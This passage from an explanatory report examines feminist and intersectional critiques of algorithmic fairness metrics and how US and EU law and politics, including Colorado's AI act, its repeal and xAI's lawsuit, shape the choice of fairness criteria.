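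If the programme has 11 places, admitting all three women leaves eight for the men. The men's admission rate falls from 33% to 27%, so two men who would have got in under equal rates do not. Someone who wants admissions to ignore race and gender will reject Kong's policy, and someone who supports demographic parity may too, because the policy deliberately departs from it.

Kong calls the usual debiasing "weak" fairness and contrasts it with "strong" fairness, which would mean designing systems to challenge oppression. For COMPAS, that means asking whether the software should help continue or change the present pattern of imprisonment. In *(Un)Fairness in AI*, published on the Blog of the APA, she concedes that such questions "might sound too radical or idealistic".

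Another criticism is that computational solutions "almost exclusively focus on disadvantage", as Hoffmann wrote in *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), which Decker and Leicht-Scholten quote. She argued that this focus leaves unquestioned the norms that produce advantaged people and promote their interests.

Suppose an employer's model ranks applicants with unbroken careers higher. Women rank lower because they more often took time off to raise children. An engineer corrects this by adding points to women's scores. Women and men now get jobs at the same rate, but an unbroken career is still the standard for a good worker, and a man who left work to look after his mother is still ranked lower. If the employer asked whom this standard favours, it might check whether unbroken careers predict good work.

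Fairness formulas treat groups symmetrically, since a ten-point gap is the same size from either side. Hoffmann's criticism applies to how people use the formulas when they treat one group as normal and the other as in need of help. In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors measure harm to disadvantaged groups, test whether the model overestimates dominant groups, and rerun it without the features that mostly benefit the dominant groups. Auditors could do this with existing tools.

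### How fairness papers use intersectionality

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) checked whether AI researchers engage with intersectionality as its theorists understand it. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning" and selected 30 papers from AI conferences, journals and books. They wrote three or four questions for each of six themes that Collins and Bilge consider central to intersectionality. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

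| Theme | What the questions were about | Papers that engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Balancing technical needs, community needs and power | 97% |
| Social inequality | How far the work considers the roots of inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | Commitment to justice and to the views of subordinated groups | 83% |
| Relationality | Links between researchers' choices, the technology and the people affected | 60% |
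| Social context | Whether the setting and its history shaped the research | 57% |
| Social power | The power relations in which the researchers take part | 53% |

The standard for engagement was low, and engagement was often superficial. Only 7% of the papers answered three or more of the questions on relationality. Of the papers that cited intersectionality scholarship, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of those that did not. However, the 25% represents two of eight papers, so the difference could be due to chance. The ratings also involve judgment, and only 11 of the 30 papers were rated by three people.

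Ovalle and colleagues' examples are more persuasive than their percentages. One team handled "intersectional fairness" by joining the columns for ethnicity and marital status into a single variable called EthnicMarital. Other researchers began by discussing power and oppression but then only compared rates between subgroups. Many also wrote as if software exercised power by itself, which draws attention away from the people who build it. Ovalle and colleagues object to treating subgroup fairness as the whole of intersectionality, though they do not reject subgroup fairness itself.

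Decker and Leicht-Scholten describe five obstacles that help to explain these findings:

1. Intersectionality is an open concept, and engineers need exact definitions. Collins warns that a finished definition would misread its complexity.
2. Computer scientists reduce the concept to a problem they can solve, then cite one another for it. One survey cites Kearns and colleagues and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues on intersectionality, although both wrote only about subgroup fairness.
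3. Developers seldom question their own position. Decker and Leicht-Scholten borrow the term "coding elite" for a class of people whose technical control gives them power over others, and who may not notice their own biases.
4. Fixed categories are easy to measure, so developers pick the ones in their data instead of asking which matter in the particular setting. Large, visible groups get attention first.
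5. Fairness metrics stop at the system's output, but the same decision can affect people very differently. Developers of multi-purpose systems often do not know where others will use them.

Developers could overcome some of these obstacles with better habits. The vagueness of the concept is a harder problem, because if every exact definition is wrong, nobody can check a company's claim that its system meets the standard, or a critic's claim that it doesn't. Decker and Leicht-Scholten accept that some simplification is unavoidable and want tools that preserve the core of the idea, but they have yet to develop them.

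The effects of decisions are easier to study. Mirsch and colleagues cite research by Zezulka and Genin on a labour-market programme that allocated its places fairly according to the criteria applied. Unemployment still did not improve, because the model underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. An audit of the allocation alone would have missed this.

### Gender as a process

In *Rethinking Bias and Fairness in AI Through the Lens of Gender Studies*, Nino and Lisi reject the way fairness metrics treat gender, as a fact about a person recorded in a column of the data. They rely on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued in *Gender Trouble* (1990) that gender is performative. The term comes from the study of language, where it applies to statements such as "I pronounce you man and wife", which changes a couple's status at a wedding instead of describing it. Nino and Lisi (2024),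 in *Exploring the Question of Bias in AI through a Gender Performative Approach*, explain that for Butler gender works in a similar way. People become women and men by repeating social norms, and have no gender before they do so. On this view, even the division of bodies into two sexes is a product of those norms.

If that is right, software that sorts people by gender helps to produce the categories it appears to record. Nino and Lisi give the example of COMPAS, which sorts male offenders into eight types and female offenders into eight different ones. The phrase "inadequate parenting" appears in one of the women's types but in none of the men's. They argue that such labels use existing norms to define the criminal woman or man, and that the software then assesses people against that definition. But they do not test whether the labels changed anyone's risk score or sentence. Separate types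 might also reflect real differences in how women and men offend, which is an assumption behind gender-specific risk scores.

The performative view has a clearer consequence for a column that allows only "male" or "female". Kong describes what happened to Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, at airport security. The officer had to press a "male" or "female" button, and the scanner compared the passenger's body with what its makers considered normal for that gender. Costanza-Chock's body differed from both norms, so either button would have set off an alarm and led to a further search.

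An audit that uses the same two categories can miss this. Suppose officers record 1,000 passengers as women and 1,000 as men, and each group includes 20 nonbinary people. In each group, the scanner gives a false alarm for all 20 nonbinary people and for 5% of the other 980. The false alarm rate is 6.9% in both groups, so the scanner passes a test for equal error rates even though it falsely flags every nonbinary passenger.

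A third value in the gender column would reveal the problem if passengers were willing to declare it. It would not satisfy someone who holds the performative view, because officers would still sort passengers by gender and the scanner would still treat some bodies as abnormal. A scanner without a gender setting would be a better solution. But many gaps do not come from a setting that an engineer can remove. For example, a bank that deletes its gender column may still treat women worse, and without that data it will have more difficulty noticing the disparity.

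### Whether to keep the categories

Gender scholars disagree about whether to give up categories such as "woman". Dill and Völkle (2023), in *Zur Gratwanderung Intersektionalität und Technikgestaltung*, explain the dispute using three approaches that the sociologist Leslie McCall distinguished in 2005. Anticategorical research takes such categories apart and examines how people came to use them. Intracategorical research studies differences within one group. Intercategorical research compares groups, so it needs the categories, at least for now.

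Those who want to drop the categories worry that every form asking people to choose between "male" and "female" strengthens the division. A single label also hides many differences among the people it covers. A yes-or-no column for disability, for example, puts a wheelchair user and an autistic person in the same group, although they may need very different support.

Those who want to keep demographic categories argue that inequality is invisible without them. Dill and Völkle give the example of German citizens whom landlords treat as foreigners. Statistics that divide people by nationality miss this discrimination. One remedy is to let people voluntarily state which groups they belong to and which groups others assign them to. The second matters because landlords act on what they see, whatever the applicant's own identity. Asking about it would make a survey longer, however, and researchers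 have no established categories for it.

Kong, Ovalle and colleagues, and Mirsch and colleagues would all keep categories but treat them as provisional, and Mirsch and colleagues want developers to document who defined the categories and for what purpose. They also recommend letting people describe themselves. This approach creates more and smaller groups, whose error rates are harder to measure. Labels also change over time, which makes it difficult to compare figures from year to year.

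Collecting such data also carries risks, particularly for people with reason to fear surveillance. Mirsch and colleagues therefore want communities to have the right to refuse collection. If the risks outweigh the benefits, they would redesign the system to work without the data.

There is a strong case for keeping demographic categories for audits. Amsterdam found the disparities in its welfare model only because it could look up applicants' gender and nationality, which it had kept out of the model. Using the categories only for audits limits the harm of sorting people, but it cannot show how the model treats a group that the city never recorded.

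### Situated knowledge and the charge of partisanship

If categories come from people with particular interests, the same may be true of the rest of a system. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued that all knowledge is situated, meaning it comes from someone in a particular place, body and social position. She criticised the ideal of objectivity as a "view from nowhere". Bath illustrates the idea with Alison Adam's study of CYC, a program begun in the 1980s to store human common sense. Its designers assumed that common sense follows logical rules and is the same for everyone. Adam argued that the program represented the outlook of well-educated, middle-class Western men. It could not represent knowledge that comes from bodily experience, such as a midwife's, and so excluded it from what counted as knowledge.

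Many feminist scholars add that people who face oppression often understand it better because they deal with it every day. Mirsch and colleagues stress that this insight comes from reflection and shared experience, not from identity alone. This insight gives developers a practical reason to consult the people a system will be used to assess. In Amsterdam, for instance, welfare recipients objected to screening everyone, an objection that developers could not have discovered by comparing error rates between groups.

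ProPublica and Northpointe had opposite interests in the COMPAS dispute, but both could work from the same arrest counts. Their positions mattered more when they chose which rate to compare. Situated knowledge is most useful for understanding choices of that kind, and it does not make every number a matter of perspective.

Scholars who believe that nobody is neutral have a reason to state their own position, so that readers can take it into account. Mirsch and colleagues describe themselves as white scholars at European universities who put equity before equality and favour reparative approaches to historical injustice. Ovalle and colleagues make a similar statement. Activist groups go further. Signatories of the Radical AI Principles, which Bath quotes, promise to resist interlocking systems of oppression, and they count capitalism as one of them.

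One objection to such commitments is that they make fairness partisan. A court or welfare office serves people of every political view. If its idea of fairness includes reparations or opposition to capitalism, citizens who reject those aims have good reason to distrust its decisions, and the next government can replace that idea with its own. By contrast, anyone can check published error rates.

The usual reply is that a metric that looks neutral also favours some interests over others. Decker and Leicht-Scholten call the choice of objective function, the quantity a system is trained to maximise, a highly political decision because it affects who gets resources over time. A bank that trains its model to maximise profit has already prioritised its own interests before anyone compares women with men. Mirsch and colleagues add that people who test only for gaps between groups implicitly assume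 that the rest of the process is fair. Wachter and colleagues made a related point about criteria that treat the status quo as a neutral baseline.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a metric is neutral, but it doesn't show that the feminist side is right or that every choice is equally partisan. A rule that people can accept for different reasons is less partisan than one that requires them to share a theory of society. Some of the feminist proposals meet that standard. Someone who opposes reparations may still want developers to consult the people affected or to explain why a system is needed. Kong's admissions policy doesn't meet it, because the case for the policy depends on accepting that past exclusion justifies unequal rates today.

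### Proposals and how far anyone has tried them

In *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten propose using personas, a method from software design. A persona is an invented person whose goals and circumstances represent those of a larger group. They cite “Lea”, whom other researchers created for an online learning platform for women in technology. Lea is ambitious and organised, has two children and a husband who works part-time, and finds gender stereotypes annoying, all details that a label such as “woman, 35 to 44” would leave out.

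Decker and colleagues want to develop personas together with the people affected, include privileged people among the personas, and use them from the design of a system to its monitoring. They acknowledge that personas are expensive, depend on the setting and can reproduce stereotypes. Error rates cannot be measured on invented people, so personas could help a developer decide what to test but could not replace the test. Decker and colleagues leave trials of their proposal to future work.

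Design justice has had more practical use. It gives the people affected by a design a leading role in decisions, in the spirit of the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us". Vethman and colleagues describe a project in which Suresh and colleagues worked with activists who monitor feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Official records of these killings are often incomplete, so the researchers and activists designed data sets and machine learning models that help find and analyse cases.

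That project built a new tool for people who wanted one, which is easier than reforming a lender's or a court's system against the owner's interests. Research on borrowers in India, which comes closer to that situation, found that a technical route for complaints did not fit people's circumstances and proposed collective, anonymous complaints instead. Shame or fear of disadvantage can stop people from complaining alone, as Vethman and colleagues explain, and an equal error rate does little for a borrower who is too ashamed to report an error.

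Mirsch and colleagues offer ten desiderata, which they describe as minimal requirements rather than a checklist. They say developers should question claims of neutrality, state their own position, name racism or sexism instead of speaking only of "bias", and avoid ranking one form of oppression above another. They also want developers to map who holds power around a system, follow its effects over time, and look for ways to use AI against inequality.

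The most demanding of the ten recommendations is to match a system's purpose to its setting, which can mean not deploying it. Mirsch and colleagues consider it necessary not to deploy a system when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from social conditions that the system cannot fix, or when preventing the harm would take more resources than a technical project can have. They expect software only to avoid reinforcing oppression, not to end it.

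The existing way of deciding can also be biased, as Amsterdam's was, so a developer would have to compare the system's expected harm with that of the process it would replace. Mirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are complex and costly to meet, and that researchers still need to study whether they are feasible.

Vethman and colleagues did try out their recommendations on practitioners, although only in discussion. They collected 268 papers that mention intersectionality from two conferences on AI ethics, kept the 63 that took a broader view of it, and extracted 206 recommendations. They sorted these into five themes:

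- working with other disciplines before settling technical details
- reflecting on the team's own position in society
- sharing control with affected communities, and paying them for their work
- analysing who holds power over the system and who might suffer from it
- questioning data and metrics, beginning with the "zero question" of whether AI suits the problem at all

They discussed draft versions with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, managers and a human rights lawyer. Participants thought the recommendations could help them persuade funders and project leaders to involve communities. But they doubted they could often ask the zero question, because some projects are funded on the condition that they use AI. One participant said that most projects in their career had tried to do as much as possible with the available data, without asking whether the analysis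 would give a meaningful answer.

Some participants also feared making mistakes. They were used to knowing their tasks in advance, ideally from a checklist, and one asked how anybody could check all the intersections. Vethman and colleagues advise such people to start small, for example by inviting a colleague from another field or contacting a few civil society organisations.

The workshop gathered interested professionals' opinions of the advice but did not test whether following it would make a system treat anyone better. The participants had volunteered and all worked at the same institute, so sceptical developers might react differently. Vethman and colleagues also have not yet checked the recommendations against the priorities of activists or people harmed by AI systems.

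## Fairness criteria in law and party politics

American law forbids treating people worse because of their race or sex. In areas such as employment, it also forbids neutral rules that disadvantage one group without good reason. Some debiasing methods correct that disadvantage by treating some people worse because of their race or sex. The Biden administration told federal agencies to fight both kinds of discrimination in AI, but President Trump has told them to stop acting against the second kind. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to guard against both, then repealed that requirement in May 2026, before it took effect.

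### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer commits it by rejecting a woman for being a woman, or by choosing a neutral-looking requirement in order to keep women out. Disparate impact concerns practices that disadvantage a group, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company had required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that either measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

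A disparate impact case about hiring has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice selects one group at a markedly lower rate. Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rough guide.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refused to adopt.

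The ban on disparate treatment resembles equal treatment as a fairness criterion, although a rule that used proxies chosen to exclude women would meet the criterion and still be illegal. The first step of a disparate impact case compares selection rates, as demographic parity does. At the second step, an employer may keep a practice that causes a gap if it selects people who can do the job, so the doctrine also partly resembles equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people.

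The two doctrines can pull an employer in opposite directions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a hiring test.

| Pass mark | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 70 for men, 65 for women | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 65 for everyone | 60 | 40 | 67% |

Separate pass marks for men and women satisfy the four-fifths rule, but a man who scores 67 is rejected while a woman with the same score gets the job. That is disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. The ban appears to rule out Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds wherever a hiring score counts as an employment test. Lowering the pass mark for everyone avoids this problem but leaves a gap between men's and women's pass rates that the employer may have to defend. In 2025, the Supreme Court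 held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof when they sue for discrimination, so the rejected man's case would be as strong as a woman's in the same position.

New Haven, Connecticut, faced this conflict in 2003 after an exam for promotion to lieutenant in its fire department. Twenty-five of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white pass rate, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had passed then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that the city had acted because of race, which it could do only with strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

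The court added that employers may consider race beforehand, when they design a test to be fair to everyone. A company could argue that reweighing and constrained training are similar to designing a fair test. These debiasing methods use group membership to build a model, but if the finished model has no such feature, it applies one rule to every applicant. A rejected applicant could answer that giving extra weight to one group's records is still a preference. *Ricci* concerned a paper exam and does not settle this disagreement.

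### The executive orders

President Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" to which automated systems contribute, which covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The order also directed agencies to use AI in a way that advances equity. In October 2023, Biden signed a broader order on safe and trustworthy AI. His stated reason was that AI had already deepened discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care, and he said his administration would not tolerate its use against people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". He told the attorney general to coordinate civil rights enforcement and other departments to write guidance on the use of AI in hiring by federal contractors and in tenant screening.

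Neither order named a fairness criterion. Their meaning depended on how the word "unjustified" was interpreted. Nearly everyone opposes unjustified differences, but people disagree about which differences are unjustified.

Trump revoked both orders on January 20, 2025. That April he signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, ordering agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to eliminate the doctrine as far as the law allows. He invoked the principle of "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". He argued that disparate impact creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups' results differ, which pushes employers into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits.

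The first part of that account overstates the law, because an employer can defend a practice at the second step. The second part has some support, since New Haven discarded its exam for this reason. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact suits themselves.

In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the leading threat to accuracy, citing image generators that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini had. He also objected to "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism". All of his examples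 of ideology come from the left, so contractors have much clearer warning about left-wing bias than about right-wing bias.

Trump issued another order in December 2025, targeting state AI laws. He wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results", and he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

Whether debiasing makes results false depends on the method. A chatbot that misstates who served in an army to make its answer more diverse gives false information. A bank that lends to a woman whose score indicates a 40% chance of repaying makes a decision that other people may think unwise or unfair, but it doesn't misstate her chance. Calling that decision false leaves out the question of how the bank should treat its applicants.

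Democratic voters favour equal impact more often than Republican voters do, and the parties' leaders divide the same way. Governors have been less predictable. For example, the Democratic governors of Colorado and Connecticut resisted their own party's bills.

### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of attributes such as race, sex, age or disability. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination.

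The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the duties that came with this. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and check every year that the system was not discriminating. It had to tell people when such a system would help decide their case, and give those it turned down a chance to correct their data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Developers and deployers had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

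The act did not specify which rates to compare or how large a gap was too large. Deployers chose their own metrics and had to list them in an impact assessment. A company that completed the required steps was presumed to have taken reasonable care. A lender could therefore report equal precision across groups, as Northpointe did, without reporting that its false positive rates were unequal.

The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 7 and the House by 41 to 22, with about six House Democrats joining most Republicans against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Its sponsor, Democratic senator Robert Rodriguez, said high-risk discrimination was at its core. Consumer Reports supported it as a baseline of accountability for decisions about housing, lending and work.

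Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings about its cost to the industry and about a patchwork of state rules. He also objected to its standard, writing in a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He described the act fairly, but employers had been liable for unintended disparate impact since *Griggs*, and the act added a duty to look for it before anyone sued.

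Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, objected that the bill singled out AI and ignored the same discrimination offline. It also argued that a biased outcome cannot always be traced to the data, the model or the person who approved it. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

| Date | What happened |
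|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs the act, with duties to begin on February 1, 2026 |
| May 2025 | A bill to amend the act fails |
| August 2025 | Legislators postpone the duties to June 30, 2026 |
| April 9, 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI sues to block the act |
| April 24, 2026 | The Justice Department joins the suit on xAI's side |
| April 27, 2026 | The court suspends enforcement |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs a replacement law |
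| October 6, 2026 | The state publishes interim draft rules for the new law |
| January 1, 2027 | The new law takes effect |

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI alleged that the act would make developers give up objective truth-seeking to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The company brought six constitutional claims, including free speech and equal protection claims. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law.

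The government made two equal protection arguments, which Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarise as compelling discrimination and allowing it. The first is the argument from *Ricci* applied to software. Systems will inevitably show gaps between groups, and a company that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". (Calibration here means adjusting results by group, which is nearly the reverse of the fairness criterion with that name.)

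This pressure is real, because a company cannot be sure in advance which gaps a court would find unlawful. But the act covered only unlawful differences, and it also counted unlawful differential treatment as discrimination, so separate thresholds could have made a company liable under the same definition. A company could also narrow a gap without adjusting anyone's result by group, for example by dropping an irrelevant feature or collecting better data.

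The second argument concerned an exemption, which the Justice Department (2026) described as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms that advance diversity. One of its officials, Harmeet Dhillon, said that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal. The text was narrower than the department's description, exempting the use of a system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. This covers advertising a job to more women but not preferring women once they have applied. Someone who rejects all distinctions by race or sex would still object, because an employer could use the exemption to aim an advertisement by either.

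No court ruled on either argument. Five weeks after xAI sued, legislators replaced the act with a text that Polis's task force had negotiated. The new law passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's page on it, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

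DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and review decisions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), deployers must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision must receive a plain explanation within 30 days and can ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and "does not default to the system output". Deployers must offer this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

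These rights help a person whose file contains a mistake. They are much less useful against a gap between groups, because a woman who learns why a lender refused her still does not know how often it refuses other women. The law requires companies to keep records that demonstrate compliance, but its record-keeping section does not require approval rates by group.

People can still bring discrimination claims under older law. The new law sets out how courts should divide fault between a developer and a deployer in such cases. It also voids contract clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A company that fears a lawsuit therefore still has a reason to test its system.

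The near-unanimous votes suggest that both parties can accept notice and human review. They are weaker evidence that Democrats changed their minds about disparate impact, because legislators voted after two years of failed negotiations, with the old act about to take effect and a federal lawsuit under way.

In December 2026, weeks before the new law was due to take effect, its rules were still in dispute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) asked for another 12 months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that the promise was not binding. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

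The April court order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The docket showed no such filing by mid-November. Companies will have legal duties from January 1, 2027, but the attorney general, the only official who can enforce them, may not be able to do so right away.

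### The European Union

European law has a similar pair of doctrines. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The European Court of Justice has also limited how far an employer can correct for group membership. In *Kalanke* (1995), it ruled against a Bremen law that automatically gave promotions to women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider the individual man's circumstances. Software that applies a lower threshold to every woman looks more like the Bremen law.

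The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals more directly with the data. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Because this may require information that privacy law normally protects, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, the article allows providers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

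Privacy law does not list gender and age as specially protected data, so a bank can compare women with men under the ordinary rules. But it needs the special permission to compare women of different ethnic backgrounds, so the permission is especially important for intersectional testing.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, and relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". More companies could then check for bias, but more companies would also hold records of people's ethnicity or health. The same proposal would have moved the start of the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

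The AI Act leaves open which fairness criterion to use. Lau (2025), in *Rewriting the Narrative of AI Bias*, criticises it for requiring bias checks without clear guidance on what counts as bias or how to assess it. Writing about health care from a feminist perspective, Lau also objects that the act treats bias as a technical fault to correct and overlooks the history that produced it, such as medical research that took men's bodies as the norm. More precise guidance would answer the first criticism but not the second.

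EU equality law only partly recognises intersectional discrimination. Wolters notes in *Beyond Silos* that the legislation generally treats each ground separately, even though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17 grounds, which allow more than 131,000 combinations. The leading case is *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension to his partner only if they had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when he was 64, so no gay member of his age could have qualified in Ireland. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category. The trial court in the General Motors case had reasoned similarly four decades earlier.

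The European Parliament called for change in a 2022 resolution. A 2023 directive on equal pay partly made that change by defining pay discrimination to include discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground. But the directive adds no duty for employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. A migrant woman can therefore bring a pay discrimination claim as a migrant woman, but her employer may have no figures on migrant women's pay as a group.

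### Who chooses the criterion

Some rules specify a fairness measure. New York City's audits of hiring tools must compare selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, which in effect measures demographic parity, including for intersecting groups. But the city set no maximum allowable gap, so an employer can publish a large one and still comply. The federal four-fifths rule sets a threshold, but it only helps decide whether an employer needs to explain a gap.

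Elsewhere, legislators have delegated the choice of fairness criterion. Colorado's 2024 act would have judged a company's risk programme partly against standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization. The EU's AI Act likewise lets providers show compliance by following technical standards, which gives the committees that write them considerable influence over what "bias" means. In the United States, a president can decide which cases federal agencies pursue, and the next can reverse that decision, as Trump did. When these authorities don't specify a metric, the company that builds or buys a system often chooses one, and it has an obvious reason to pick one on which it does well.

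Judges have made some of the clearest choices between fairness criteria, but they have not always chosen the same one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court in effect put calibration first. A defendant complained that COMPAS had taken his gender into account, and the court allowed this because it made the risk score more accurate. A man in a Wisconsin court can therefore still get a higher score because other men reoffend more often. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice in effect put equal treatment first when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums if statistics showed different risks. Insurers in the EU can no longer charge a man with a clean driving record more because other men crash more often.
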